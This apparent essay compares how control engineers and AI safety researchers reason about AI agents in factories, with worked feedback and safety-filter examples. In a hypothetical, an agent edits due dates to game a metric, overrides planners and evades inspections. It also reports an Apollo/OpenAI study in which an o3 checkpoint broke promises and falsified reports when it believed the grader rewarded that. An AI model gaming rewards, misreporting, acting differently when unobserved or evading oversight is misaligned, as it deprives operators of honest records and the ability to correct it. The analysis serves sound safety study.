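# How Control and Manufacturing Engineers and AI Safety Researchers Reason About the Risks of Advanced AI

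## The two communities and how their fields work

Control engineers design controllers that use measurements of a physical or other dynamic system to keep it behaving as required. Manufacturing engineers plan and run the production of goods, and most modern factories depend on such controllers. AI safety research, a younger field that grew out of machine learning, studies how advanced AI could cause severe harm and how to prevent that harm. The fields now overlap because researchers and companies have begun connecting AI agents to factory equipment. These agents are programs that use a large AI model to pursue a goal over many steps with software tools or machines.

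Suppose a milling machine in a metal-parts factory breaks down at two in the morning while a rush order is waiting. *DScheLLM* (2026), which proposes using a language model for rescheduling, lists breakdowns, new and cancelled jobs, and changed processing times as frequent events that can each invalidate the existing schedule. In this factory, an AI agent reads the fault message, works out a new job sequence for the remaining machines and sends it, without human approval, to the manufacturing execution system, the software that issues instructions to machines and operators.

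An automation engineer who has to sign off this arrangement will probably start by asking how many machines and which kinds of disturbance it can handle, and how old its data can be. The next questions are about failure: how many reschedules in a thousand send a part to a machine that can't hold it, and what the line falls back on if the agent produces no valid plan within thirty seconds. A common fallback is a dispatching rule, which is a simple instruction such as "run the job with the nearest due date". The engineer can ask all of this without any view about what the agent is "trying" to do.

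An AI safety researcher is more likely to start with training. Suppose the developers rewarded the agent for keeping down the number of late orders in the company database. The agent may have learned to schedule well, or it may have learned to lower the count by editing due dates. Either version could look fine in a test, so the researcher also wants to know whether the agent behaves the same when nothing suggests that anyone is checking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that some models have begun to show "evaluation awareness", the ability to tell a test from real use, and that this erodes trust in some assessments.

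These questions depend on each other. The engineer's failure rate comes from acceptance tests, and it carries over to the night shift only if the agent acts the same way in both. Even an agent with a good goal can be bad at scheduling. *DynaSchedBench* (Cao, Yuan and Liu, 2026) tested language-model agents in a simulated workshop with adjustable difficulty and found that most did not consistently beat strong dispatching rules. Giving the agents complete information about the workshop sometimes led to worse decisions than giving them a short summary. Dispatching rules used as a fallback may therefore perform about as well as the agent they back up, at least for the models tested. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that such models produce partly random outputs, so without a reliable check before execution, an error can damage equipment or halt production.

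The unattended rescheduler is still ahead of most published practice. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) screened 2,341 publications and analysed 88. Three quarters of the systems were at technology readiness levels 4 to 6, which run from validation in a laboratory to demonstration in a realistic setting, and only 9.1% had evidence of deployment. Most of the systems helped users, monitored equipment or tuned processes; planning and scheduling were less prominent. A literature survey misses systems that companies build but don't disclose.

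### The engineering side

"Engineers" here covers at least four groups, and they would not all ask the same thing about the milling machine.

Control theorists supply the mathematics. They study dynamic systems, meaning systems whose behaviour changes over time, and distinguish the plant from the controller. The plant is the system being controlled, such as a furnace, a robot arm or a whole process line (the word does not mean "factory"). The controller is the device or program that determines what to do to it. The plant's state is the set of quantities an engineer would need to know now to predict its later behaviour, given its future inputs. For a furnace, these might be the air temperature and the heat stored in the walls. Feedback means using measurements of the plant's behaviour to correct it. *Feedback Systems*, a textbook by Åström and Murray (2008), describes the basic loop, in which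 the controller senses what the system is doing, compares that with the desired behaviour, then computes and applies a correction. A thermostat controls a heater this way.

A little arithmetic shows why such a simple idea needs a theory. Let $e_k$ be the furnace's error at minute $k$, in degrees above or below the target. Each minute the controller changes the temperature by $-K$ times the error it measures, while a disturbance $d$, such as a draught, pushes the temperature too. Then

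$$e_{k+1} = (1-K)\,e_k + d.$$

With $K = 0.5$ and no draught, an error of 10 degrees shrinks to 5 and then to 2.5. With $K = 2.5$ the controller overcorrects, and the same error becomes −15, then 22.5, and keeps growing. The furnace and thermometer are the same in both cases, so the feedback itself causes the growing error. For any $K$ between 0 and 2 the loop is stable in Åström and Murray's sense, meaning that bounded disturbances produce bounded errors. A stable loop can still be inaccurate. If a steady draught lowers the temperature by one degree a minute, the furnace with $K = 0.5$ settles two degrees below its target unless the designer adds a term that corrects for accumulated error.

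A good result in control theory generalises this kind of statement. Under stated assumptions about the plant and the disturbances, the theorist proves that the loop stays stable or rejects disturbances well, then usually shows it working in simulation or on hardware. The papers appear in journals such as *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* and *Automatica* and at the Conference on Decision and Control. The International Federation of Automatic Control and the Control Systems Society of the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, organise much of the field. Control has many applications. IEEE Boston's *Control Systems* page mentions paper, water and pharmaceuticals among the products that depend on it, and *Control for Societal-Scale Challenges Roadmap 2030*, edited by Annaswamy, Johansson and Pappas (2023), collects work by more than a hundred authors on subjects from climate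 change and power grids to pandemics and robots.

Control theorists have also noticed language models. In *President's Message*, the column that the society's president writes for members, Beck (2026) wrote about "Large Language Models for Control Design" in February and "Safety in Controls" in August. Her predecessor, Magnus Egerstedt, titled a 2024 column "Chatbots as Tools or Existential Threats".

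Manufacturing and industrial engineers work one level up, on workshops, production plans and supply chains. They are the most likely to build the rescheduling agent. They publish in journals such as the *Journal of Manufacturing Systems*, the *International Journal of Production Research* and the *Flexible Services and Manufacturing Journal*, judging by the reference list of *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026), which evaluates three language models on scheduling problems. A good result in this field is a method that finishes the work sooner, at lower cost or with fewer late orders than an established method, preferably on data from a real factory. Proofs are welcome, but few managers will wait for one before using a method.

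This literature often refers to two programmes. Industry 4.0, which its German proponents announced in 2011, connects machines, sensors and data in factories. Industry 5.0, which the European Commission introduced in 2021, aims to make industry human-centric, sustainable and resilient. In *Agent Manufacturing*, Zhang (2026), a mechanical engineer, argues that AI agents are a further new development. Under Industry 4.0, Zhang points out, planners still decided what to make, how to schedule it and how to respond to unforeseen disturbances, though analytics could support their decisions. Zhang gives an example that combines current and near-future deployments, in which a scheduling agent finds that the best press for an order is busy and negotiates with the agents representing other machines until one job runs on two of them. This is planners' work, which the agent in the metal-parts factory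 has also taken over.

Functional safety specialists focus more narrowly on protective systems that must work when needed, typically something like a light curtain that stops a press when a hand crosses it. Their colleagues in system safety look at the whole arrangement of machines, software, people and management, since accidents can happen even when every component works. Both groups put much of their knowledge into standards, such as IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and ISO 13849 for the safety-related controls of machinery. They also publish in journals such as *Reliability Engineering & System Safety*. A team succeeds when an independent assessor accepts its argument that it has found the hazards and shown that the protection fails rarely enough. Faced with the rescheduling agent, a functional safety engineer might first ask whether any schedule could switch off the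 light curtain. If none can, a bad schedule costs money but does not disable that protection. Zhang's comparison of manufacturing paradigms lists IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 as the basis for validating Industry 4.0 systems, but lists validation as an open research problem for systems that foundation-model agents coordinate.

Human factors researchers study the person at the console. They ask, for example, whether the night supervisor will really read the next schedule after two hundred good ones, and whether the display would let the supervisor spot a mistake in time. Their usual evidence is an experiment with operators, often in a simulator, that measures errors, workload or the time people need to take over. Journals such as *Human Factors* and *Ergonomics* publish these studies. Researchers give the most weight to findings that hold for trained operators under realistic pressure, which makes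 good studies slow and expensive.

### AI safety research

AI safety researchers mostly study foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Large language models are the best-known kind. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until the outputs score well. Nobody writes down the resulting behaviour, and the model has no equivalent of the furnace's $K$ that an engineer could check against a safe range.

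Reinforcement learning is an especially important training method for agents. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for them and shifts towards the actions that earned more. It learns a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions, so a policy does the same job as a controller. Production researchers use the method too. Cao and colleagues describe schedulers that learn dispatching policies this way, and cite studies in which such schedulers did poorly on problem sizes they had not met in training. For language models, the reward often comes from people who compare two answers and pick the better one, or from an automatic check that the model completed a task.

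Either way, the reward is a stand-in for what people want. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, and Casper and Mindermann note that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. The difference between goals and behaviour matters in the late-orders example. An agent that leaves the due dates alone in every test has behaved as intended, but it might have done so because it learned to schedule honestly or because the tests never gave it write access to the database.

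Of these terms, "agent" is the easiest to misunderstand, because both communities had definitions before language models arrived. The broadest comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, which counts anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, even a thermostat. The German engineering guideline VDI/VDE 2653, which Henkel and colleagues quote, calls a technical agent "an encapsulated hardware or software entity with specified objectives" for controlling a technical system. Older industrial agents fit that description well. They follow rules or optimise a given quantity, and they coordinate through fixed protocols, such as bidding for jobs. Henkel and colleagues extend the idea to systems in which a foundation model interprets the situation and selects and carries out the actions. Casper and Mindermann's definition emphasises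 the lack of supervision rather than specified objectives. It describes an AI that plans and adapts over several uncertain steps "with little to no human oversight". An engineer and a safety researcher could therefore agree that a factory "uses agents" while thinking of quite different machines.

Casper and Mindermann's document gives a convenient picture of AI safety research. It came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026 and had more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, including academics and staff of AI companies and government institutes. It covers general-purpose AI and explicitly excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars, which control engineers have studied intensively. It sorts research into four areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, monitoring systems and intervening once they are running, and making society more resilient to failures. Three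 branches are enough to follow the comparison with engineering.

Alignment researchers develop training methods and examine what those methods produce. A good result is a method whose effect holds in situations the training did not cover. A clear demonstration that a model misbehaves under some condition also counts, and can attract more attention than a fix. Control theorists also value counterexamples. John Doyle made his name in 1978 by showing that a widely taught design method guarantees no margin for error. But his counterexample applied to the design method itself and anyone could check it on paper, whereas a demonstration on one language model may not carry over to the next version.

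Evaluation researchers measure what models can do and what they tend to do. One popular benchmark that Casper and Mindermann describe grades models on software tasks by how long the tasks take human professionals, from seconds to hours. Predicting behaviour outside the laboratory is harder, and Casper and Mindermann acknowledge consistent gaps between benchmark scores and the real tasks that agents can do reliably. A test is useful if its results still hold after deployment. Automation engineers would recognise this aim, but the machines they test, unlike some AI models, show no sign of knowing that they are being tested.

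Governance researchers work on rules and institutions for deciding which risks should trigger a delay, who may inspect a company's models, and how to report incidents. They publish through think tanks and government institutes as much as through journals, and they usually consider a proposal successful when a developer, regulator or standards body adopts it. Casper and Mindermann exclude AI policy research from their scope, but their companion report on managing the risks of agents sets out ten principles, including least privilege, interruptibility and human oversight, that could also appear in an engineering handbook.

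The technical branches publish at machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and in preprints, company reports and posts on sites such as the Alignment Forum. Their work can reach readers within days of completion, whereas safety standards take years to revise. Each pace suits its subject reasonably well, since a press may run for decades and a language model may be out of date in months. But the rescheduling agent is awkward for everybody because it puts a short-lived model inside a long-lived factory.

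### People and ideas that belong to both

The two communities overlap, and some of the works above are hard to assign to just one. Cao and colleagues presented a paper at ICML on job-shop scheduling, a classic production problem. Donta, Saleh and colleagues, who wrote *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (2026), come mostly from computing and systems departments, but their list of challenges includes alignment and loss of control. Casper and Mindermann count models that output robotic actions as general-purpose AI, so a robot arm that runs on a foundation model falls within both their subject and control engineering.

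Safety researchers have also borrowed vocabulary from systems engineering. Casper and Mindermann take the terms specification, validation, verification and assurance, and keep the traditional distinction between validation, which checks that the developers built the right system, and verification, which checks that they built it correctly. For the agent in the metal-parts factory, verification would show that its schedules minimise late orders. Validation would check whether minimising late orders was the right goal, which is close to the alignment researcher's original question.

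Several researchers have ties to both fields. Anca Dragan, a roboticist who has led AI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, helped write Annaswamy and colleagues' road map for control. So did Dorsa Sadigh, who studies how robots can learn what people prefer, and Mykel Kochenderfer, who worked on aircraft collision avoidance before researching how to validate AI systems. Henkel and colleagues' survey of factory automation quotes Russell's definition of an agent, and Russell is on the steering committee of the Singapore document. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) argues for combining control theory's safety methods with generative AI.

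## What "control" means to each side

In May 1960, *Science* published a warning about learning machines by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) took much of its evidence from an IBM checkers program. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the program could beat its programmer, so in Wiener's view it had already escaped its maker's complete control. Wiener also wrote that a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. He therefore argued that people who can't interfere with a machine once it is running should check beforehand that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

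Arthur Samuel, a pioneer of machine learning at IBM, created the checkers program and replied in *Science* that September. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that it has no will and, barring a rare malfunction, produces only what people have put into it. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from those by rules the programmer specified. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* recounts that the exchange reached the newspapers. Automation was spreading quickly at the time. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) reports that American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later.

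Wiener's example doesn't require the bottle factory to have a will, though Samuel was right that it has none. Filling the warehouse is a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense, because it follows from the owner's instruction to maximise output. Samuel's more substantial claim was that a machine does nothing until someone has told it how to proceed. This fitted the checkers program fairly well, since the program adjusted the weights of factors its programmer had supplied, but it fits a foundation model much less well because the model's behaviour comes from training.

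Two decades later, Samuel still thought Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on a calmer paper that Wiener had written in 1952. He attributed its calm partly to Wiener's belief that computers would always be severely limited, which Samuel said had turned out to be wrong. That error rather helps Wiener's later case, since it removes one reason to stay calm.

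### Holding a target and holding authority

Wiener used "control" both for regulating a machine through feedback and for deciding whether people or machines are in charge. Control engineers mostly kept the first meaning. *Overview of the Field*, a chapter in a report on the discipline, acknowledges that the word's meaning varies between communities and defines control as "the use of algorithms and feedback in engineered systems". Its examples include fly-by-wire aircraft and the protocols that regulate Internet traffic. The *Control Systems* page on IEEE's technology site says that a control system drives a process towards a specified setpoint. An engineer would say that a furnace is under control if its temperature stays within some tolerance of the setpoint under every disturbance the design allows for. To show this, the engineer needs a model of the furnace, a measurement of its temperature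 and a setpoint.

AI safety researchers usually mean that people keep the authority to constrain, correct or halt a system that pursues goals. They often define control by describing its loss. ASIS International, summarising the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describes loss of control as a hypothesised malfunction in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control, and which may be hard to reverse. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists the ability to evade oversight and to carry out long-term plans among the conditions for it. Definitions still differ a good deal, so it is hard to say whether a given incident counts as loss of control. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) uses the term "AI control protocols" for the narrower work of designing safeguards that should hold even if a model is trying to get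 around them.

A system can be under control in one sense but not in the other. An engineer would say the furnace with a gain of 2.5 is out of control because its error grew with every correction, but nobody has lost authority over it, since an operator can cut the power. If the rescheduling agent in the metal-parts factory keeps late orders at 2%, exactly on target, but quietly reverses any change that a planner makes to its schedule, the workshop is under excellent control by the engineering definition, while a safety researcher would say that the planner has lost control of the agent.

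Part of the confusion comes from where each side puts the agent in its control diagram. An automation engineer treats the agent as the controller and the workshop as the plant, meaning the system being controlled. A safety researcher treats the agent as the plant, and the controller is some combination of people, training methods and monitoring software. The two could therefore use "the control system" to mean different things without noticing.

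The word "people" is also vague. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* observes that fables like "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which Wiener was fond of, take the point of view of a machine's designer rather than its user. An agent that obeys the factory's owner perfectly may leave the planner and the machinists with no say.

### What delay does to a correction

Authority and feedback are separate ideas, but keeping authority can depend on feedback. Wiener pointed out that human action "is a feedback action", so the strength to stop a machine doesn't help someone who lacks the information to know it needs stopping. He compared this to ataxia, a condition in which patients may have sound muscles but can't stand because they can't sense their body's position. Late information can be nearly as bad as none, as when a driver with working brakes sees a wall too late to avoid hitting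 it.

A small calculation shows how much damage delay can do. Let $e_k$ be an error in period $k$ that grows by half each period if nobody corrects it. A controller that subtracts 1.2 times the current error gives

$$e_{k+1} = 1.5\,e_k - 1.2\,e_k = 0.3\,e_k,$$

so an error of 10 falls to 3 and then to 0.9. Now let the controller apply the same correction to the previous period's reading:

$$e_{k+1} = 1.5\,e_k - 1.2\,e_{k-1}.$$

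If an error of 10 appears where there was none before, the next values are 15, 10.5, −2.3, −16.0, −21.3, −12.7, 6.4, 24.9 and 29.7. The controller keeps correcting for an error that has already changed, and the swings get larger. Substituting $e_k = z^k$ gives $z^2 - 1.5z + 1.2 = 0$, whose roots are a complex pair with modulus $\sqrt{1.2} \approx 1.10$. The error oscillates because the roots are complex, with an amplitude that grows by the modulus, or about 10% per period.

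A gentler correction would work here. With growth $a$ and gain $K$, the delayed loop settles only if

$$a - 1 < K < 1.$$

Below the lower limit the correction is too small to offset the growth, and above the upper limit it overshoots by more each time. For $a = 1.5$ the gain must lie between 0.5 and 1, whereas without the delay any gain between 0.5 and 2.5 would work. Once the error doubles each period ($a = 2$), the two limits meet and no constant gain works.

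A more sophisticated controller can still cope by using the old reading, its last correction and a model to predict the current error, then acting on that prediction. Whether this works depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose the designer believes that the error doubles each period and sets the controller to cancel all of the growth it predicts. The loop still settles if the error actually grows by a factor of 2.3 each period, but not if it grows by a factor of 2.4.

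This example illustrates delay and is not a model of AI. Nobody has shown that misalignment is a single number, let alone that it grows at a constant rate. But the example helps explain why people who can intervene are not necessarily in control. A planner who reviews the night's schedules each morning has full authority over the rescheduling agent, but may be making corrections for workshop conditions that have already changed.

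### The argument that alignment is a control problem

Feedback keeps furnaces and aircraft on target, and it might do the same for an AI system's goals and behaviour. Perrier argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment research. In Perrier's view, much of that research consists of observations about specific models and lacks the mathematics to generalise them or compare techniques. Perrier also sees no clear account of how safeguards at different levels interact, and proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, from hardware through training and behaviour to society. An engineer could use it to spot, for example, a badly designed data pipeline in the training layer that undermines an output filter in the layer above.

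Some alignment researchers make a related argument about AI systems that go on learning after release or help to build their successors. They think it hopeless to give such a system perfect values at the start and trust that they will survive. Developers should instead keep testing the system and correcting it, as a navigator does with a ship. The general argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems change, and they meet situations that nobody foresaw, so no initial setting will keep them aligned for good.
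2. Feedback can hold a changing system near a target despite such disturbances.
3. To use feedback, a designer needs a usable model of how the system responds to corrections, a way to measure its state, and a stated target.
4. AI developers have these things or can get them.
5. The system does not choose its behaviour by anticipating its controller.
6. So alignment is a control problem, and the guarantees of control theory can carry over to it.

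The fifth premise is on the list because the ordinary guarantees depend on it. Perrier doesn't rely on it and would use game theory where it fails.

The first two premises are the strongest. In the example above, an uncorrected error grew by half each period. If the developers start with an error a hundred times smaller, they postpone the same failure by only about 11 periods, because $1.5^{11}$ is close to 90. A suitable correction shrinks the error however large it was at the start. Unlike furnace operators, developers can often pause an AI system between rounds of training and test it for as long as they like, which removes much of the delay. But they have to be willing to wait, and pausing doesn't help with a copy that is already working in a factory.

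**A usable model.** Perrier gives a toy example that joins a model's training to its behaviour:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = c^{\top} w_t + v_t.$$

Here $w_t$ is the list of numbers inside the AI model, $u_t$ is the update that training applies to them, and $y_t$ is a score for the model's behaviour, such as a measure of toxicity. The vector $c$ sets how much each number contributes to the score, and $\xi_t$ and $v_t$ are random noise. The aim is to keep $y_t$ near a target $y^{*}$ without making large updates. In control theory's standard solution, a Kalman filter estimates $w_t$ by combining a prediction from the equations with the noisy score, and a linear rule computes the update from that estimate. The engineer can design the two parts independently and still get the best combination, by a theorem called the separation principle.

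The elegance depends on knowing $c$. In a real language model, the effect of one internal number on toxicity depends on billions of others and on the prompt, so there is no fixed $c$. Perrier accepts that such systems are enormous and highly non-linear, but replies that control theory has tools for uncertain systems and can give useful bounds from approximate models. Engineers often manage with crude models. They can design a thermostat knowing little more than that heating raises the temperature.

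In AI training, even the direction of a correction's effect is sometimes unclear. Suppose developers penalise an agent every time they catch it editing due dates. The agent may lose the tendency, or it may learn which edits the developers catch. In the second case, the behaviour they measure improves, while the behaviour they don't measure may get worse. An engineer who did not know whether turning a valve would raise or lower the pressure would find out before closing the feedback loop.

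**A measurable state.** An AI developer can read every number in a model exactly, whereas an engineer cannot measure the temperature at every point in a furnace wall. But no one can yet tell from a model's numbers what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. Perrier treats research on interpreting a model's internals as a complement to control theory because it might supply better state variables.

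Developers who watch only a score can miss most of what is going on. Suppose Perrier's equations have two internal numbers and the score depends only on the first. The filter then gets no information about the second, which drifts with the noise in training. If that noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per step, the second number is uncertain by about 1.0 after 100 steps, and the uncertainty keeps growing while the score stays on target. Control theorists call such a quantity unobservable. More measurements would help if they cover what matters. A toxicity score, for example, would not show whether the metal-parts factory's agent will tamper with orders.

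**A stated target.** A control engineer usually gets the target from someone else, such as a metallurgist who specifies the furnace temperature. Alignment researchers have to work out what people want, and people may disagree or change their minds when they see the results. Keeping a toxicity score below a threshold is a clear target, but it is only part of what researchers mean by alignment.

This is a difference of degree. The quadratic cost in Perrier's example weighs missed targets against large updates, and someone has to choose those weights, just as a production manager has to weigh late orders against overtime. Periodic correction also allows people to revise the target as they learn. The premise holds well for narrow tasks with agreed measures and less well for broader ones. Companies would like to hand tasks over to agents in roughly the same order, from narrow to broad.

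### When the plant anticipates its controller

Control engineers assume that a furnace won't behave better when an inspector is present, and few would think to write this down. Wiener did consider it. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* recounts his distinction between a devil that lashes out at random and one that adapts like a player in a game, which he considered more dangerous. The adaptive devil needn't be conscious. It only needs a score and a way to adjust its moves to raise that score, and reinforcement learning provides both.

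The simplest form of the problem is gaming a proxy, which means raising a measured quantity without improving the thing it stands for. Let $L$ be the number of orders that are really late in the metal-parts factory, and let $g$ be the number that the agent hides by editing due dates. The database then reports

$$m = L - g.$$

Training that rewards a low $m$ gives the same reward for $L = 0$ and $g = 0$, which the managers want, as for $L = 12$ and $g = 12$. A stronger reward for a low $m$ doesn't favour the first solution, and it may favour the second if editing a date is easier than fitting in a job. Economists know a version of this as Goodhart's law, which Perrier states as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

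Engineers have long dealt with false sensor readings. If a temperature probe slips out of a furnace, it reads too cold and the controller overheats the metal. Engineers often add a second probe because the two are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time. Redundancy is less reliable with a learned agent, because training strengthens whatever raises the reward, including a false reading, whereas a loose probe has no tendency to slip in the direction that improves the score. If the reward depends on two databases and the agent can edit one as easily as the other, it may learn to edit both.

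A model can game a measure without knowing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to run right. The paper itself studies what it calls reward-seeking, in which a model represents its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeker acts identically to a model that wants to do what its developers intend.

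To separate them, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, gave models false beliefs about the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues' full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes the procedure. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals according to which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy got the reverse. If the style follows the grader's supposed preference in both copies, the model is siding with the grader. The measure is the difference

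$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where the first term is how often the model uses style $f$ when it believes that the grader wants $f$ and the other party doesn't, and the second is how often it uses $f$ when it believes the opposite.

The researchers included an opposing party because, in early trials that changed the model's beliefs about only one party, models inferred the wishes of the others from it. A model that adopted the grader's style might simply have concluded that users would like it too. The researchers used training documents instead of putting the grader's preference in the prompt because models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test. In one transcript, which the researchers describe as cherry-picked, a model chose the users' side because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice.

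They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 variants, covering three coding styles and every pairing among the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. On average over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the models had not just become more responsive to everyone.

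The most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then can finish its task only by using it. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents swapped these preferences, it did so 9% of the time. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run. A second test, which tempts the model to falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

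The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any of the documents, so the false beliefs made a promise-breaking model mostly honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded, rather than making an honest model dishonest. The rise in grader-following was also weaker and less consistent on two of the four main coding tests. The researchers don't know why, but the models may have failed to recall the documents there. Also, a company would not release a checkpoint without safety training.

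The method worked fairly well when the researchers tried it on models they had trained to please one party. It identified the right party in most cases, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The researchers also tried the method on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. In one, the average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the same model without that training. In the other, a weaker cheater, the shift was 15 points, compared with 2 without the training.

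The experiment should look familiar to a control engineer because it resembles system identification, in which an engineer applies a known signal to a plant and measures the response. Here the signal is a belief about the controller. A furnace's response to such a signal is zero by construction, so the fifth premise holds. The response of the late o3 checkpoint was large, at least on these tasks. Højmark and colleagues warn that a developer who corrects such a model's behaviour may be changing only its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They cite earlier work in which safety training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

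### The reply from robust, adaptive and game-theoretic control

Perrier gives two answers to the objection about gaming. The first is that the objection applies to any approach that optimises a stated objective, so it can't count against control theory in particular. The second is that control theory has methods for dealing with opponents and uncertain models. The first answer is correct but doesn't solve the problem. Whether the second works depends on the method.

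In robust control, the designer assumes that the real system lies within stated bounds and looks for a controller that works everywhere inside them. In the delay example, suppose the designer knows only that the error grows by a factor between 1.3 and 1.7 each period. A gain of 0.73 then guarantees that the error shrinks by about 15% a period in the long run, for any factor in that range. If the factor were known to be 1.5, the best gain would shrink the error by 25% a period, but that gain would fail at 1.7, so the designer accepts the slower correction.

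The same reasoning works against gaming if someone can bound the deception. If the agent can hide at most two late orders, a report of zero means at most two orders are late. The factory can get such a bound by ordinary means, such as denying the agent write access to most due dates. A safety filter, which checks each proposed action before a machine carries it out, also relies on such limits. Robust control offers little help with an agent whose options nobody has been able to list.

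An adaptive controller estimates how the plant behaves from recent readings and adjusts itself to match, which is useful if the growth rate changes from week to week. But if the agent has falsified the readings, the controller adapts to a false estimate of the plant. Perrier counts reinforcement learning as a learning-based form of control, and Højmark and colleagues found the problem in that kind of loop. Adaptive control needs at least one signal that the agent can't influence, such as delivery times that customers confirm themselves.

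Game-theoretic control is the most direct reply, because it drops the fifth premise and treats the AI system as a player. Suppose the agent gains one point for each due date that it edits unnoticed and loses nine points for each edit that an inspector finds. If the inspector checks a random fraction $p$ of orders, an edit earns on average

$$(1-p) - 9p = 1 - 10p,$$

which is negative once $p$ exceeds 10%. A reward-seeking agent that believed this would leave the dates alone. The factory would get honest records without anyone having to settle what the agent "really" wants, and many engineers would regard that as a success.

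A safety researcher would probably ask what happens on the night shift. If the agent can tell that nobody inspects orders after midnight, then $p$ is zero for those orders and the agent once again gains by editing them. It still wants that gain as much as before, because the inspections only changed what it gets by cheating. So the scheme works as long as the agent can't predict which orders will be inspected, and this gets harder to ensure as models get better at recognising tests.

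The method also requires someone to specify the game. In Perrier's equations, each player chooses from a stated set of actions. Even these games can be too hard to solve in practice. Perrier applies the equations mainly to interactions between AI systems, and largely leaves games between AI agents and their human overseers, including the analysis of deception, to future research. An engineer can probably list the actions well enough for a rescheduling agent with access to one database. An agent with general access to the company's network might find an action that isn't on the list, such as changing which orders the inspector receives.

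## Keeping a system within safe limits

Random inspections keep an agent honest only if it believes it might be caught and wants to avoid the penalty. Control theorists have an approach to safety that is meant to work whatever the agent wants or believes. An engineer specifies the states that must never occur, such as a collision, and then works out which other states would make them unavoidable. The controller has to keep the system out of both sets of states.

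### The point of no return

Bajcsy and Fisac explain the idea with a self-driving car that is approaching a traffic jam. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. To stop, it needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 40 \text{ metres}.$$

When the stationary queue is 45 metres ahead, the car therefore has 5 metres to spare. After one more second at the same speed, the gap is 25 metres. The car hasn't touched anything yet, but even with full braking it will now hit the queue at about 12 metres per second.

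The failure set contains every state that counts as a failure. If $d$ is the gap to the queue, these are the states with $d < 0$. The safety value function $V$ gives the smallest gap the car will ever have from now on if it does its best to avoid a crash:

$$V(d, v) = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{t \ge 0}\, d_t = d - \frac{v^2}{10}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the car's policy, and the best policy is to brake fully at once. The value $V$ is 5 at 45 metres and −15 at 25 metres, where the car is 15 metres short of the room it needs to stop. The safe set contains every state in which $V$ is at least zero. At 25 metres the car is outside the safe set but has not yet collided, so a test that records only collisions would miss the moment the car left the safe set.

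A safety filter uses these definitions to supervise another controller. Its monitor checks whether the system would still be in the safe set after a proposed action. Its fallback is a policy designed only to avoid failure, in this case by braking fully. An intervention rule allows the action if it passes the check and otherwise substitutes the fallback.

Suppose the filter runs ten times a second and the driving software keeps proposing to hold the car's speed. The car travels 2 metres in each tenth of a second. The filter allows the action at 45 metres, because the value would still be 3 afterwards, and at 43 metres, because it would still be 1. At 41 metres the filter brakes, and the car stops with 1 metre to spare. The filter would do the same whether the software had a bug or was trying to cause a crash.

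Few passengers would enjoy this. A gentler design, which engineers call a control barrier function, limits how quickly the margin may shrink and otherwise changes the proposed command as little as possible. One such rule is that the margin may shrink each second by at most its current size. If $u$ is the car's acceleration, the rule works out as

$$u \le 5\left(\frac{V}{v} - 1\right).$$

A car travelling at 20 metres per second would start to slow down 60 metres from the queue. If it were still going that fast at 45 metres, it would have to brake at 3.75 metres per second squared. The rule requires full braking only when the margin reaches zero.

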